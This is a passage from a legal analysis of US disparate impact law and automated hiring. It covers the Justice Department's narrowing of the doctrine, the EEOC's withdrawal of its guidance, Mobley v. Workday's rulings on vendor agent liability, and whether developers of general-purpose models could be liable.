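The Office derives from this a lenient standard for business necessity and stricter requirements for plaintiffs on causation and on alternatives. It considers all three limits essential. In its view, the employer's judgment should prevail if the cost or effectiveness of an alternative is "reasonably debatable".

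The Office presumes that aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements, among other selection procedures, are job-related. The Supreme Court struck down both in *Griggs*, where it accepted a finding of no discriminatory intent and ruled against Duke Power anyway. The Office tries to reconcile its view with that case by pointing to signs of intentional discrimination, such as the company's rigid segregation of jobs by race and the timing of its tests. Those signs may explain why the company deserved to lose, but they were not the basis for the Court's ruling.

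The Office is more convincing about the burden of validation. It counts 34 items of documentation that the Uniform Guidelines treat as essential for a criterion-related study, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity. A small firm could hardly meet these demands even if it understood them. That supports simplifying the rules or letting small firms share evidence, but it doesn't justify letting an employer use an untested ranking merely because it sounds relevant.

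The opinion does not address age discrimination, since age classifications do not receive the same constitutional scrutiny as racial ones. The Office accepts that statistics can still help prove a pattern of intentional discrimination. It also insists that white and male applicants can bring disparate impact claims on the same terms as everyone else.

### The reply from former EEOC leaders

On July 1, a group that included the former EEOC chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang published a rebuttal, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises. They argue that the Office ignores the "deprive or tend to deprive" language that has been in Title VII since 1964, and that nothing in the statute supports a presumption that selection procedures are job-related. They also think the Office relies too much on Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci* and neglects the majority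 opinion, which had already worked out how disparate impact and disparate treatment fit together.

The statute's history undercuts the Office's position on business necessity and alternative practices. In *Wards Cove*, the Supreme Court said that a practice must serve legitimate employment goals "in a significant way". Congress found that standard too lenient in 1991, and the Office's standard is more lenient still. The 1991 Act also requires courts to apply the concept of an alternative practice as the law stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the Court decided *Wards Cove*. The Office still cites *Wards Cove* for the rule that an alternative must be equally effective, taking cost into account. It could instead cite similar language in *Watson*, from 1988, but only four justices joined that part of the opinion.

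The former leaders also object that the Office has no evidence that employers make race-based decisions to avoid liability. New Haven did so in *Ricci*, but it lost the case, so an employer that gives in to this pressure without good reason is already liable under existing law. Neither side seems to have good evidence of how often employers do this.

Their answer to *Callais* is weaker. Burrows, in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), writes that the case was about intentional, race-based redistricting, whereas Title VII's impact provisions are race-neutral. The facts are very different, but the Supreme Court read something close to an intent requirement into a voting law that Congress had amended to cover results. The justices might do the same to employment law.

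As an example of what the doctrine has achieved, Burrows also cites the EEOC's 2021 settlement with Stan Koch & Sons, a trucking company that had rejected women as drivers solely because of a strength test. The company had no evidence that the test was related to the job, and many of the women had already done the work successfully. If courts adopted the Office's view, the company would probably win, because it is at least plausible that truck drivers need to be strong.

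Burrows considers the danger greater with AI because few other laws give employers a reason to check that an automated hiring tool works. A poor ranking can look satisfactory for years, even to an employer with a commercial interest in hiring good staff, because the employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed.

### Rescinding the Uniform Guidelines

The EEOC has rescinded or plans to rescind much of its older guidance, including the Uniform Guidelines. The table shows the status, as of early December 2026, of the items that matter most for automated hiring.

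| Document or requirement | Purpose | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action guidelines (1979) | Advised employers on voluntary plans to correct imbalances | EEOC rescinded them in July 2026 |
| Guidance on criminal records (2012) | Advised employers on when rejecting people with records might be discriminatory | EEOC rescinded it in October 2026 |
| Workforce reports (1966) | Gave the EEOC figures on employees' race and sex | EEOC voted in December 2026 to end them |
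| Uniform Guidelines, interpretive part (1978) | Explain how to validate a selection procedure | Rescission pending |
| Uniform Guidelines, record-keeping part (1978) | Require records of selection procedures and their results by group | EEOC plans to rescind it after public comment |

The EEOC expected to take final action on the interpretive part in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). In October the White House was reviewing it, the last stage before publication, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* described the agency as close to finishing. There was no sign of a final rule by early December, so the Guidelines appear to be in force for now.

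The EEOC adopted the Guidelines jointly with three other bodies, and its rescission would not bind them. One of the three, OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has already removed the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations, citing the June opinion. The change took effect on July 31, but NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* notes that federal agencies must still use job-related, professionally developed selection procedures.

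Employers may not gain much from the rescission. An employer whose practices have an adverse impact will still have to prove business necessity in court, but without an official method for proving it. According to the National Law Review, courts may still treat the Guidelines' validation principles as persuasive because they draw on decades of research and Supreme Court precedent. Judges could also keep using the four-fifths rule as a convenient benchmark. The test for statistical significance never depended on the Guidelines.

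The record-keeping part may matter more to the rejected applicant. If employers no longer have to keep selection data by race, sex and ethnic group, some will stop collecting it, and the applicant's lawyer will have no selection rates to compare. An employer that expects a lawsuit must still preserve the records it has, and may want them for its own defence. The National Law Review advises employers to keep analysing their data, but through their lawyers so that the results stay privileged. Applicants and researchers would then see very little of that analysis.

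The vote to end workforce reporting removes another source of information. Employers with at least 100 employees had to report their staff by job category, race, sex and national origin every year. The EEOC estimated that this took employers 5.2 million hours and cost them about $273 million a year. Hsu (2026) reports in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* that the agency used the figures for six decades to look for signs of discrimination. Investigators could use the reports to decide which employers to look at, but the reports covered employees rather than applicants, so they could not have revealed the ratio of 0.70 in the résumé example.

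### What still binds employers

Title VII has not changed, and subsection (k) still contains the three-step test. Neither the EEOC nor the Justice Department can overrule Supreme Court decisions such as *Griggs* and *Teal*. National Law Review's *The Death of Disparate Impact?* (2026) describes the June opinion as binding only on the EEOC, which will not bring disparate impact claims. Private plaintiffs can still bring them, and so can state agencies under their own laws.

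The EEOC still relies on the statutory test when the test supports its position. It plans to rescind its 1980 guidelines on national origin, which presume that a rule requiring workers to speak only English can violate Title VII. To justify this, it cites the 1991 amendments, the same provisions that the Office wants to narrow, which make the plaintiff prove that a specific practice causes a disparate impact.

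Private lawsuits are an imperfect substitute for federal enforcement. An individual applicant has to find a lawyer, pay for a statistician and persuade a judge to order the employer to hand over its records, even if the job would have paid only $18 an hour. Lawyers are most likely to take cases against large employers or vendors, where thousands of applicants can sue together. A company that uses a badly written prompt to screen 60 applicants is less likely to be sued.

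Employers also can't assume federal policy will stay the same. A future administration could restore the guidance and resume enforcement, and an employer that had thrown away its validation work would have to redo it. In the meantime, Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) expects the Office's arguments to appear in court challenges to disparate impact claims.

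The EEOC can affect private suits directly by issuing a formal written interpretation of Title VII. An employer that relied on the interpretation in good faith has a defence, even if a court later finds it invalid. The June opinion does not qualify, because it comes from the Justice Department. If the EEOC formally adopted the same reading and employers relied on it, some rejected applicants could lose their claims even though no court had agreed with that reading.

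### If courts adopted the opinion

The Office does not discuss AI, but its reading would change the résumé example at every step. At the first step, the applicant would have to show a plausible causal link before the court ordered the employer to produce its records. The Office's summary of the test also leaves out the exception for inseparable processes, which she would need to challenge the ranking as a whole.

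The employer could also argue that group B's résumés show less experience because of unequal opportunities elsewhere, and that the model only reflects the difference. In *Griggs*, the disparity came largely from North Carolina's schools, but the Court still held Duke Power responsible for requirements unrelated to the work.

The outcome of the second step would depend heavily on how a court described the practice. If the practice is "using software to rank résumés", it is plainly reasonable, and so is nearly every other hiring tool. If the practice is "ranking applicants by the features that this model rewards", some tools might fail. For example, a judge might well find a model arbitrary if an expert showed that it gave customer-service applicants extra points for having played lacrosse. But the Office's examples are whole categories, such as aptitude tests and SAT scores, which suggests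 that it would accept the general description. Even under the narrower description, the applicant would need evidence about how the model works.

The third step would be difficult because the samples would usually be too small. If the employer measured the two prompts' correlations with job performance, 0.30 and 0.29, on 60 hires, the 95% confidence interval for the new prompt would run from about 0.04 to 0.51, so the applicant could not prove that it was equally effective. Measuring that correlation to within 0.05 would take roughly 1,300 hires. Comparing both prompts on the same people would take fewer, but still more than most employers have. Under the Office's approach, the employer wins if the matter is debatable, which it nearly always will be with samples this small.

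Cost, at least, would favour the applicant, since a new prompt costs very little. If an employer knew that another prompt worked just as well with a smaller gap between groups and still refused to use it, even the Office would see grounds to suspect intentional discrimination.

Most deployers of general-purpose models will never be in that position. The Office's version of disparate impact is meant to expose a hidden motive, and these employers don't have one. Under that version, an employer would also be safer if it never looked for a disparity than if it found one and kept the prompt.

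The Office did not change its treatment of age claims, so an applicant over 40 could still challenge a model's ranking without having to show that anyone probably meant to discriminate. Employers already have an easier defence in these cases, however, because they need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

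## When is a software vendor liable as the employer's agent?

With federal agencies retreating from disparate impact, the law on AI hiring tools depends mostly on private lawsuits. *Mobley v. Workday* is the leading American case on whether a vendor is liable when hiring with its tools has a disparate impact. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many companies use to collect and screen job applications, in February 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through it without success. The suit names no employer as a defendant. The rulings so far settle whom the applicants can sue and which claims can proceed. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate, and Workday denies that they do.

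Workday hosts the applications for all its customers, so plaintiffs who sue it could combine data from many employers to reveal a disparity that any one employer's sample would be too small to show.

### Mobley's applications

Judge Rita Lin summarised Mobley's allegations, which she had to accept as true at that stage, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. Since 2017 he had usually found job openings on sites such as LinkedIn and followed a link to the Workday platform on the employer's website, where he uploaded a résumé that gave his college and his graduation year, 1995. Many employers also required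 him to take a Workday-branded assessment or personality test, on which he said people with anxiety or depression were likely to do worse.

Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job that he said had the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing there. He applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

The timing of the rejection email suggests that the process was automated, since a recruiter probably didn't read Mobley's application in the middle of the night. But it doesn't show that Workday's AI made a judgment. An employer's own rule, such as rejecting anyone who can't work weekends, could have produced the same email at the same hour. The difference between applying an employer's rule and making a judgment became central to the case.

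### Four ways to reach a vendor

The federal statutes on race, age and disability discrimination in employment all cover employers and employment agencies. Workday argued that a software vendor is neither. Mobley replied that Workday was an employment agency, an indirect employer, or an agent of the employers that used its software. He also claimed under California law that Workday had aided and abetted those employers' discrimination.

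| Theory | What Mobley had to allege | Judge Lin's decision in July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment agency | Workday regularly finds workers for employers | Dismissed |
| Agent | Employers handed Workday a traditional function of theirs, such as rejecting applicants | Allowed |
| Indirect employer | Workday controls access to jobs with other employers and interfered with it | Not reached |
| Aiding and abetting (California) | Workday knowingly helped an employer discriminate | Dismissed, with permission to amend |

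Under its previous leadership, the EEOC backed all three federal theories in its *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024), but took no position on whether the allegations were true.

An employment agency is a person or company that regularly undertakes "to procure employees for an employer". The EEOC argued that agencies have always evaluated candidates and referred suitable ones to employers, and that Workday's tools allegedly did the same. It relied on a 1977 case in which a county personnel board tested and interviewed an applicant for assistant town clerk, then put her on a list for the town. The court treated the board as an employment agency even though she had already applied for the job.

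Judge Lin read "procure" more narrowly than the EEOC did, to mean finding candidates. Mobley had found the jobs himself, and Workday played no part until he decided to apply. The EEOC's reading seems at least as natural, since screening candidates helps an employer obtain staff. But Judge Lin did not let Mobley amend this claim again.

The indirect employer theory comes from *Sibley Memorial Hospital v. Wilson* (1973). A hospital had allegedly kept a male nurse from female patients who wanted to hire him. A federal appeals court held that the hospital could be liable even though it would never have been his employer. Workday objected that it has no control over its customers, who can stop using its software whenever they like. The EEOC answered that the hospital didn't control its patients either, and could be liable because of its power over the nurse's access to them.

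Because the agent theory was enough to keep the federal claims alive, Judge Lin did not rule on this theory. It could still help applicants in other cases, because a vendor can answer the agent theory by arguing that the employer has too little control over it, and that argument does not help the vendor under *Sibley*.

Aiding and abetting was the weakest of the four. Mobley had to show that an employer discriminated against him, that Workday knew the employer was breaking the law, and that Workday gave it substantial help. He did not meet the first requirement because he had not accused any particular employer of discrimination. The knowledge requirement would also be a problem for most applicants. A vendor that never looks at selection rates by race or age doesn't know that a customer's results are unlawful, and the customer may not know either.

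### The reasoning behind the agent theory

Judge Lin began with the text of the three statutes, which all define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. The statutes forbid employers to refuse to hire people because of a protected trait, so under that definition they forbid an employer's agent to discriminate too. The agent's liability is in addition to the employer's, so an applicant could in principle sue both.

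That cannot cover everyone who does something for an employer, such as a courier who delivers a rejection letter. Judge Lin therefore adopted a limit from federal appeals courts elsewhere. *Williams v. City of Montgomery* (1984) held that an agent is itself liable when the employer has delegated to it functions "traditionally exercised by an employer", such as hiring or firing. *Spirt v. Teachers Insurance & Annuity Association* (1982) applied the same idea to a company that ran a pension plan and used mortality tables that gave men larger payments.

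None of those cases involved software, but Judge Lin saw no reason why that should matter, because the courts had asked what the employer delegated, not how the agent did the work. If it did, the pension company in *Spirt* could have escaped liability by selling the employer an automated system that produced the same unequal payments.

Judge Lin next considered whether employers had delegated any of their traditional functions to Workday. Those functions include rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools did both, and he could cite Workday's website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward in the recruiting process". On these allegations, Judge Lin concluded, the software was taking part in the decision, not just applying the employer's criteria "in a rote way".

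She used two examples to mark the limit. If an employer sorts its applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent. If the employer sends its rejections by email, the email provider is not its agent either. In both cases the employer has made the whole decision before the software does anything.

These examples are easy because they are far from what Mobley described, but much hiring software falls in between. An employer might list five required skills and have a tool count how many appear in each résumé, which is close to what a spreadsheet does. If the tool also treats "client liaison" as equivalent to "customer service" but "hospitality" as different, it exercises some judgment, which could disadvantage one group. Judge Lin's test would probably treat the second tool's vendor as a potential agent, but it doesn't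 specify how much judgment is enough.

### The college-screening hypothetical

At the hearing, Judge Lin asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor that deliberately sells employers a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers don't know what the tool does. The lawyer acknowledged that an applicant could sue an employer for intentional discrimination only if the employer knew about the screening. Judge Lin wrote that, without agent liability, it appeared that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination in that scenario.

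This is a good argument for making vendors liable, but it fits Mobley's own case badly. An employer that used such a tool without knowing what it did would still face a disparate impact claim, and Mobley has only disparate impact claims left. In the same order, Judge Lin dismissed his intentional discrimination claims because he had alleged at most that Workday was aware of its tools' effects. She said he could ask to restore those claims if he later found evidence of intent.

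A stronger argument for his situation is that the employer, though liable, often can't fix the tool. Judge Lin relied on a similar argument when she answered Workday's main precedent.

### Workday's objections

The precedent was *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind the judge. It held that individual supervisors are not personally liable under Title VII or the age discrimination statute, even though they are agents of their employer. Workday argued that the words "any agent" therefore only make employers liable for what their agents do.

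Workday first raised this point at oral argument, so Judge Lin treated it as waived, but she answered it anyway. The Ninth Circuit had given two reasons for not holding supervisors personally liable. First, Congress had exempted very small employers, so it could hardly have wanted to expose individual employees with limited resources to liability. Second, suing supervisors was unnecessary, because an employer that has to pay for a supervisor's discrimination will quickly stop it. Neither reason fit Workday, because it is not an individual with limited resources and Mobley had not described its tools as being under its customers' tight control.

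Workday also argued that if agents were liable, Congress would have had no reason to regulate employment agencies separately. Judge Lin replied that the two do different things and face different rules. An employment agency must not discriminate when it refers people to employers, while an agent that has taken over part of the hiring is subject to the same prohibitions as the employer. She found that Workday might be an agent but had not been shown to be an employment agency.

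These answers are persuasive, but they are the views of one trial judge on arguments that Workday had barely briefed. Other courts don't have to follow them, and the Ninth Circuit has not ruled on whether companies can be liable as agents in this way.

### A "common component"

Even if Workday was an agent, it could be liable only if Mobley identified a particular practice that caused a disparity. Workday argued that there wasn't one, because its screening varied from employer to employer. Judge Lin accepted that customers' preferences could change the results. But Mobley had applied for over 100 jobs in many industries, said he was qualified for them, and got none. She thought this made it plausible that the tools shared a "common component" that discriminated. She compared his record to a single employer turning down more than 100 qualified applicants who all had his protected traits.

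The comparison makes Mobley's evidence look stronger than it is, because he sent out essentially the same work history each time. If something in it put recruiters off, such as a series of short contracts, that could explain every rejection, regardless of his race, age or disability. With a hundred different applicants, an unrelated weakness in one résumé would hardly affect the total.

The number of rejections also means little unless we know how often other applicants succeed. If 5% of qualified applicants get past the first screening for jobs like these, someone who applies 100 times has a 0.6% chance of being rejected every time. If the figure is 2%, the chance is about 13%, so 100 rejections would be unlucky but not suspicious.

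Judge Lin did not need to resolve any of this, because a complaint only has to make discrimination plausible. An applicant usually cannot obtain selection rates until the lawsuit gets past the pleading stage. Mobley also cited research on biased algorithms and Amazon's abandoned hiring algorithm, which had disadvantaged women. But the allegations that were enough in 2024 would not come close to proving his case at trial.

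### Does the common law make Workday an agent?

Two weeks before this ruling, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. *Chevron*, decided in 1984, had required courts to defer to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Loper Bright* and the EEOC's later withdrawal of its AI guidance could have weakened the agent theory, which the EEOC had supported.

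Chang argues that it did not. Judge Lin had relied on the statutes' words and on earlier cases, not on deference to the EEOC. The Supreme Court explained in *Nationwide Mutual Insurance Co. v. Darden* (1992) that when Congress uses an established legal term without defining it, courts normally give the term its common-law meaning. Chang takes the common-law meaning of "agent" from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the common law. On this view, *Loper Bright* helps Mobley because it requires judges to focus on the statutes' text.

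Under the *Restatement*, a vendor is the employer's agent only if the employer agrees to have the vendor act for it, the vendor accepts that role, and the vendor acts on the employer's behalf and under its control. Chang considers control the only real difficulty. Because the employer can't supervise how the tool decides, a vendor can argue that it is an independent business and not an agent.

Chang's answer is "Functional Control Inversion", in which the employer gives up the individual screening decisions but keeps a general right of control through its power to change the settings, override results or cancel the contract. The *Restatement* requires no more detailed control than this over an agent's professional judgment, and a right of control counts even if the principal never uses it. For example, a lawyer is the client's agent even though the client doesn't tell the lawyer how to cross-examine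 a witness.

But customers have most of these powers over any supplier. An employer can change its email settings or cancel its email contract, but Judge Lin was surely right that the email provider is not its agent. Under the *Restatement*, a principal should also be able to give instructions while the work is under way. If an employer tells an outside recruiter to stop penalising career breaks, the recruiter has to comply or give up the work. A company with more than ten thousand customers for a standard product can decline such a request.

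More control by the employer would not necessarily strengthen the case that the vendor is an agent. If the employer could dictate every criterion, the product would be like the spreadsheet, and its vendor would not be an agent. Requiring control is also in some tension with the answer to *Miller*, which depended on Workday's customers not tightly controlling its tools. Chang cites a federal appeals decision that may ease the tension, because it distinguishes the "minimal level of control" needed for an agency relationship from the much greater control that turns an agent into an employee. So an employer could control a vendor enough to make it an agent, but not so much that suing the vendor is pointless. It is uncertain whether ordinary product settings give the employer even the minimal level of control.

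Chang is probably right that the end of *Chevron* does not threaten the agent theory, but basing the theory on the *Restatement* could make it harder to hold vendors liable. Judge Lin asked what the employer had delegated and did not require proof that the employer controlled the vendor. If a higher court applied the full common-law definition, Workday would have a better defence than under her test.

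If software only makes recommendations, Chang would treat its vendor as an agent when recruiters hardly ever depart from the software's ranking, but not when they treat the ranking as one consideration among several. This is sensible, since a formal right to disagree means little if nobody uses it. But it makes the vendor's legal status depend on its customers' habits, so Workday could be one employer's agent and not another's while supplying both with the same feature. Lawyers suing another vendor, Eightfold, avoided the agency question by relying on consumer-reporting laws.

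### Who is in the collective?

By 2025, four more applicants over 40 had joined Mobley, each having submitted hundreds of applications with almost no success. In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the age claim proceed on a group basis. Under the age discrimination statute, members of a collective action have to opt in. Preliminary certification only allows the plaintiffs to notify people who might want to join, so the standard is lenient, and Workday could challenge the group again after both sides had exchanged evidence.

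The collective covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations". Workday said that nobody fit this description because it doesn't recommend applicants. Judge Lin pointed to Workday's website, which advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations", and to a feature called Candidate Skills Match, which compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. Someone rated "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation, but she left the parties to work out whether someone rated "good" could too.

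Workday again stressed that customers choose which features to use. This time Judge Lin's answer rested partly on the definition of the collective, which excludes applicants whose employers had left the AI features off and applicants whom the software removed using only the employer's own criteria. If the AI features worked differently for different employers, or merely reproduced their preferences, Workday could present evidence of that later.

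The collective also includes people who were not qualified for the jobs they applied for. Judge Lin reasoned that a biased ranking harms applicants by denying them the chance to compete on equal terms, and that this harm is enough to seek a court order against the practice. Qualifications could matter when deciding damages. She acknowledged that mixing qualified and unqualified applicants might make a disparity harder to prove.

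Accounts of the case often mention 1.1 billion applications but disagree about which applications are included. Chang writes that the collective aggregates about 1.1 billion "processed" applications. According to the order, Workday stated that "1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday" during the period. The figure therefore covers rejected applications, and one person can account for hundreds of them. It also includes applicants under 40 and applications that no AI feature ever scored. Workday used the figure to argue that the group was too large to notify, and Judge Lin noted that this rough estimate ignored the limits in her definition. The figure is evidence of how widely employers use Workday, but it doesn't measure how many people its AI rejected.

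Elletson (2025) reported in *Workday Can't Shrink Collective Action Alleging AI Hiring Bias* that Judge Lin refused in July 2025 to remove some workers from the collective. The dispute concerned Spotlight and Fetch, two features from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024. Workday called HiredScore a separate product built on separate technology. Chang explains that Judge Lin included the features because they also scored or ranked applicants, and postponed deciding whether their algorithms were materially different. According to KCCR, applicants had until March 7, 2026 to join.

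### The age claim in 2026

The day before that deadline, Judge Lin ruled on Workday's argument that the age discrimination statute allows employees, but not job applicants, to bring disparate impact claims. That argument could have ended the collective. Two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, had read the statute that way with all their judges sitting (HR Dive, 2026). Workday also pointed out that Congress had tried and failed to amend the statute to cover applicants.

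Judge Lin disagreed. She noted that the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments based on bills that failed to pass. A 2017 decision in her own district had allowed applicants to bring these claims. Workday argued that the decision could not survive *Loper Bright*, but she replied that it had not depended on deference to the EEOC. Courts may still follow an agency's reading if they find it persuasive, and she found the EEOC's long-standing view persuasive.

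Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thought the ruling changed very little and that Workday's arguments never had much chance. That seems too dismissive of an argument that two full appeals courts have accepted. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with them, everyone in the collective would lose the claim they joined to bring, though the race claims would survive because they arise under Title VII. Workday sought permission for an immediate appeal, but Judge Lin refused in July 2026 because an appeal would not advance the litigation, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case list.

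Workday also told HR Dive that its AI recruiting tools "are not trained to use — or even identify" characteristics such as race, age or disability. That would be a good answer to a claim of intentional discrimination, but it does not defeat a disparate impact claim, because a tool without access to applicants' ages can still favour skills that recent graduates are more likely to list.

### Direct liability in California

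The March ruling dismissed the plaintiffs' claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act because they had not connected their rejections to the state. The plaintiffs then filed a new complaint alleging that Workday designs and controls its tools from its California headquarters. On June 22, 2026, Judge Lin allowed those claims to proceed. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) describes the decision in detail.

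Workday argued that it could not be liable as an agent unless its customers were liable too. Judge Lin rejected this argument under *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group* (2023), a case about a company that conducted medical screenings of job applicants for employers. In that case, the California Supreme Court held that a business with at least five employees can be directly liable under the Fair Employment and Housing Act (FEHA) if it carries out regulated activities as an employer's agent. Workday can therefore be liable for its "own engagement in FEHA-regulated activities on the employer's behalf".

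This lets applicants avoid the problem that defeated Mobley's aiding and abetting claim in 2024, because they no longer have to prove that a particular employer broke the law. But in *Raines*, the California court expressly left open how much the employer's control over its agent matters, which is also the weak point in Chang's argument. The court had relied in part on the same federal appeals cases that Judge Lin later used, and the EEOC quoted the court's reading of them in the 2024 brief, so the federal and Californian versions of the theory rely on each other. California has since adopted a similar definition of "agent" in its regulations.

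Workday also argued that applying California law to applicants elsewhere would extend it beyond the state's borders. Judge Lin answered that conduct inside California is not extraterritorial, wherever the affected worker lives. An applicant in Ohio may therefore be able to use California law against a vendor based in California, even for a job elsewhere.

She was stricter about claims that the plaintiffs had added without permission. She dismissed one plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and struck a theory that Workday was liable as a direct employer because it used the same procedures to hire its own staff. The law firm Maynard Nexsen lists the surviving claims as race and sex under Title VII, disability and age under separate federal statutes, and race, gender and age under California law.

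### Can the applicants sue as a group?

In September 2026, Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs were also seeking a class action. Class members generally don't have to opt in, so a class could be much larger than the existing age collective. On November 10, Workday opposed the class action and asked Judge Lin to break up the collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit* (2026) summarises both filings, which are the latest major step in the case as of early December.

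Workday now disputes that there is a common component, using details that were not available in 2024. The plaintiffs challenge three features: Candidate Skills Match; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a job; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters to consider. Workday says that two different companies built these features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. Fetch differs most from the others because it finds people for a vacancy. That is close to what Judge Lin thought was missing from the employment agency theory, but she dismissed that theory before Fetch entered the case.

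Workday also argues that because recruiters and hiring managers make the decisions, a court would have to decide job by job whether it acted as an agent. This may be its best argument against a class. In 2025, Judge Lin said that the AI system's impact was a common question regardless of how much weight each employer gave the system's recommendations. But that weight seems important to whether the employer delegated anything to Workday. Chang's test makes this harder for the plaintiffs because it would require evidence about recruiters' habits at hundreds of companies. The plaintiffs could try to avoid this by arguing that an employer delegates part of the screening whenever it turns on a feature that scores applicants.

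The gaps in the evidence may be more serious. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the collective. It also says the plaintiffs' expert offered no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data they obtained contains no ages. In 2025, Judge Lin had expected graduation years and work histories to stand in for ages. The plaintiffs can't use Workday's own bias tests to fill the gap, because a judge has ruled that attorney-client privilege protects those tests.

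According to Workday, the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the AI features and from nearly 500 that had not. If so, fewer than one in five of those employers used the features, which undermines the inference that Workday's AI was the common factor in all the rejections but doesn't show that the features are fair. Suppose older applicants get interviews 5% of the time without the features and 3% of the time with them. Nearly all of them would report rejection or silence from both kinds of employer, even though the features cut their chances of an interview by 40%. Detecting that difference would require selection rates by age, which the plaintiffs do not seem to have.

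Law360 reported in January 2026 that the judge questioned whether the plaintiffs' lawyers could handle a class action, saying the evidence indicated they had been "asleep at the wheel". Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the collective and refuses to certify a class, her rulings on agent liability will stand, but each applicant who wants to use them will have to prove an individual case against Workday.

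## Can liability reach the developer of the underlying model?

Workday sells hiring tools, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta train models that people use for recipes, tax questions and computer code. The rulings in *Mobley* do not decide whether the developer of a general-purpose model can be liable when an employer uses it to reject applicants. Judge Lin asked whether employers had delegated a traditional hiring function to Workday, and whether its software took part in the decision instead of applying the employers' criteria by rote. With a general-purpose model, these two questions can have different answers.

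Participation depends mostly on the prompt. If a recruiter asks whether each résumé lists a forklift licence, the model does roughly what a spreadsheet does. If she asks for a score from 0 to 100 for a customer-service job, the model's training largely determines what counts as a good applicant. Whether the employer delegated anything to the developer depends instead on how the employer gets the model.

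### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Who does the screening | Who writes the criteria | The developer's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer runs downloaded weights | Employer | Employer | Published the model, then nothing |
| Employer sends its own prompt to the developer's service | Employer, on the developer's computers | Employer | Runs the model on every résumé |
| Vendor builds a screening tool on the model | Vendor | Vendor, with some settings for the employer | Runs the model for the vendor, or only published it |
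| Developer sells its own screening tool or agent | Developer | Developer and employer | Runs the whole process, sometimes including the rejection |

Developers can most easily avoid liability when deployers download the model's weights. Chang would not hold the publisher liable because agency requires both sides to agree that one will act for the other, and a company that posts a file online doesn't know who downloads it. This seems right, but it means that a publisher that secretly trained its model to mark down graduates of historically Black colleges, as in Judge Lin's hypothetical, would escape Title VII even though it was the only party that meant to discriminate.

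The employer in the résumé example probably sends its prompt to the developer's service, which makes the developer's liability harder to decide. The developer's computers process each résumé and return the score that decides who gets an interview, much as Workday's allegedly do. If the employer had emailed the same résumés and short instructions to a freelance recruiter, it would clearly have delegated the screening. But the freelancer would have knowingly agreed to screen applicants, whereas the developer agreed to run a model on whatever its customers send, and usually nobody there reads the prompt.

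Judge Lin's test does not expressly require that knowledge or agreement, so the developer has a better defence under the *Restatement*, which requires the agent's consent. But it can't create that defence just by denying in its terms that it is anyone's agent. Chang points out that under the *Restatement* an agency exists whenever its elements are present in fact, whatever the contract calls the relationship.

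When a vendor builds a tool on the model, the vendor is the natural defendant. The developer is further removed, and how far depends on how the vendor uses the model. A vendor might use it only to extract job titles and dates from résumés, which the vendor then ranks with its own formula, or might give it the whole résumé and ask for a score. *Mobley* may involve another company's component, though Mobley sued only Workday. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, he alleged that Workday's tools integrated "pymetrics" that use neuroscience data and AI, apparently a reference to an assessment company of that name.

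A developer that sells its own screening tool is a vendor, and Judge Lin's reasoning applies to it directly. General-purpose AI agents are a harder case. "Agent" here means a model that can operate other software, not an agent in the legal sense. A manager might tell one to review the applicants in the company's hiring system and reject the weak ones. The agent then reads the applications, chooses whom to reject, and sends the rejections, so the manager has handed over the decision as completely as any employer in *Mobley*.

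The developer would reply that it never agreed to do this job. OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies* tells users of ChatGPT Agent not to make automated decisions about employment, credit or housing "without human involvement". A court might give this instruction little weight if the product does the job whenever a user asks. Judge Lin relied on Workday's advertising to decide what its tools plausibly did, so if a developer promotes its agent to recruiters, applicants will probably cite that advertising against it.

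### Is supplying the judgment enough?

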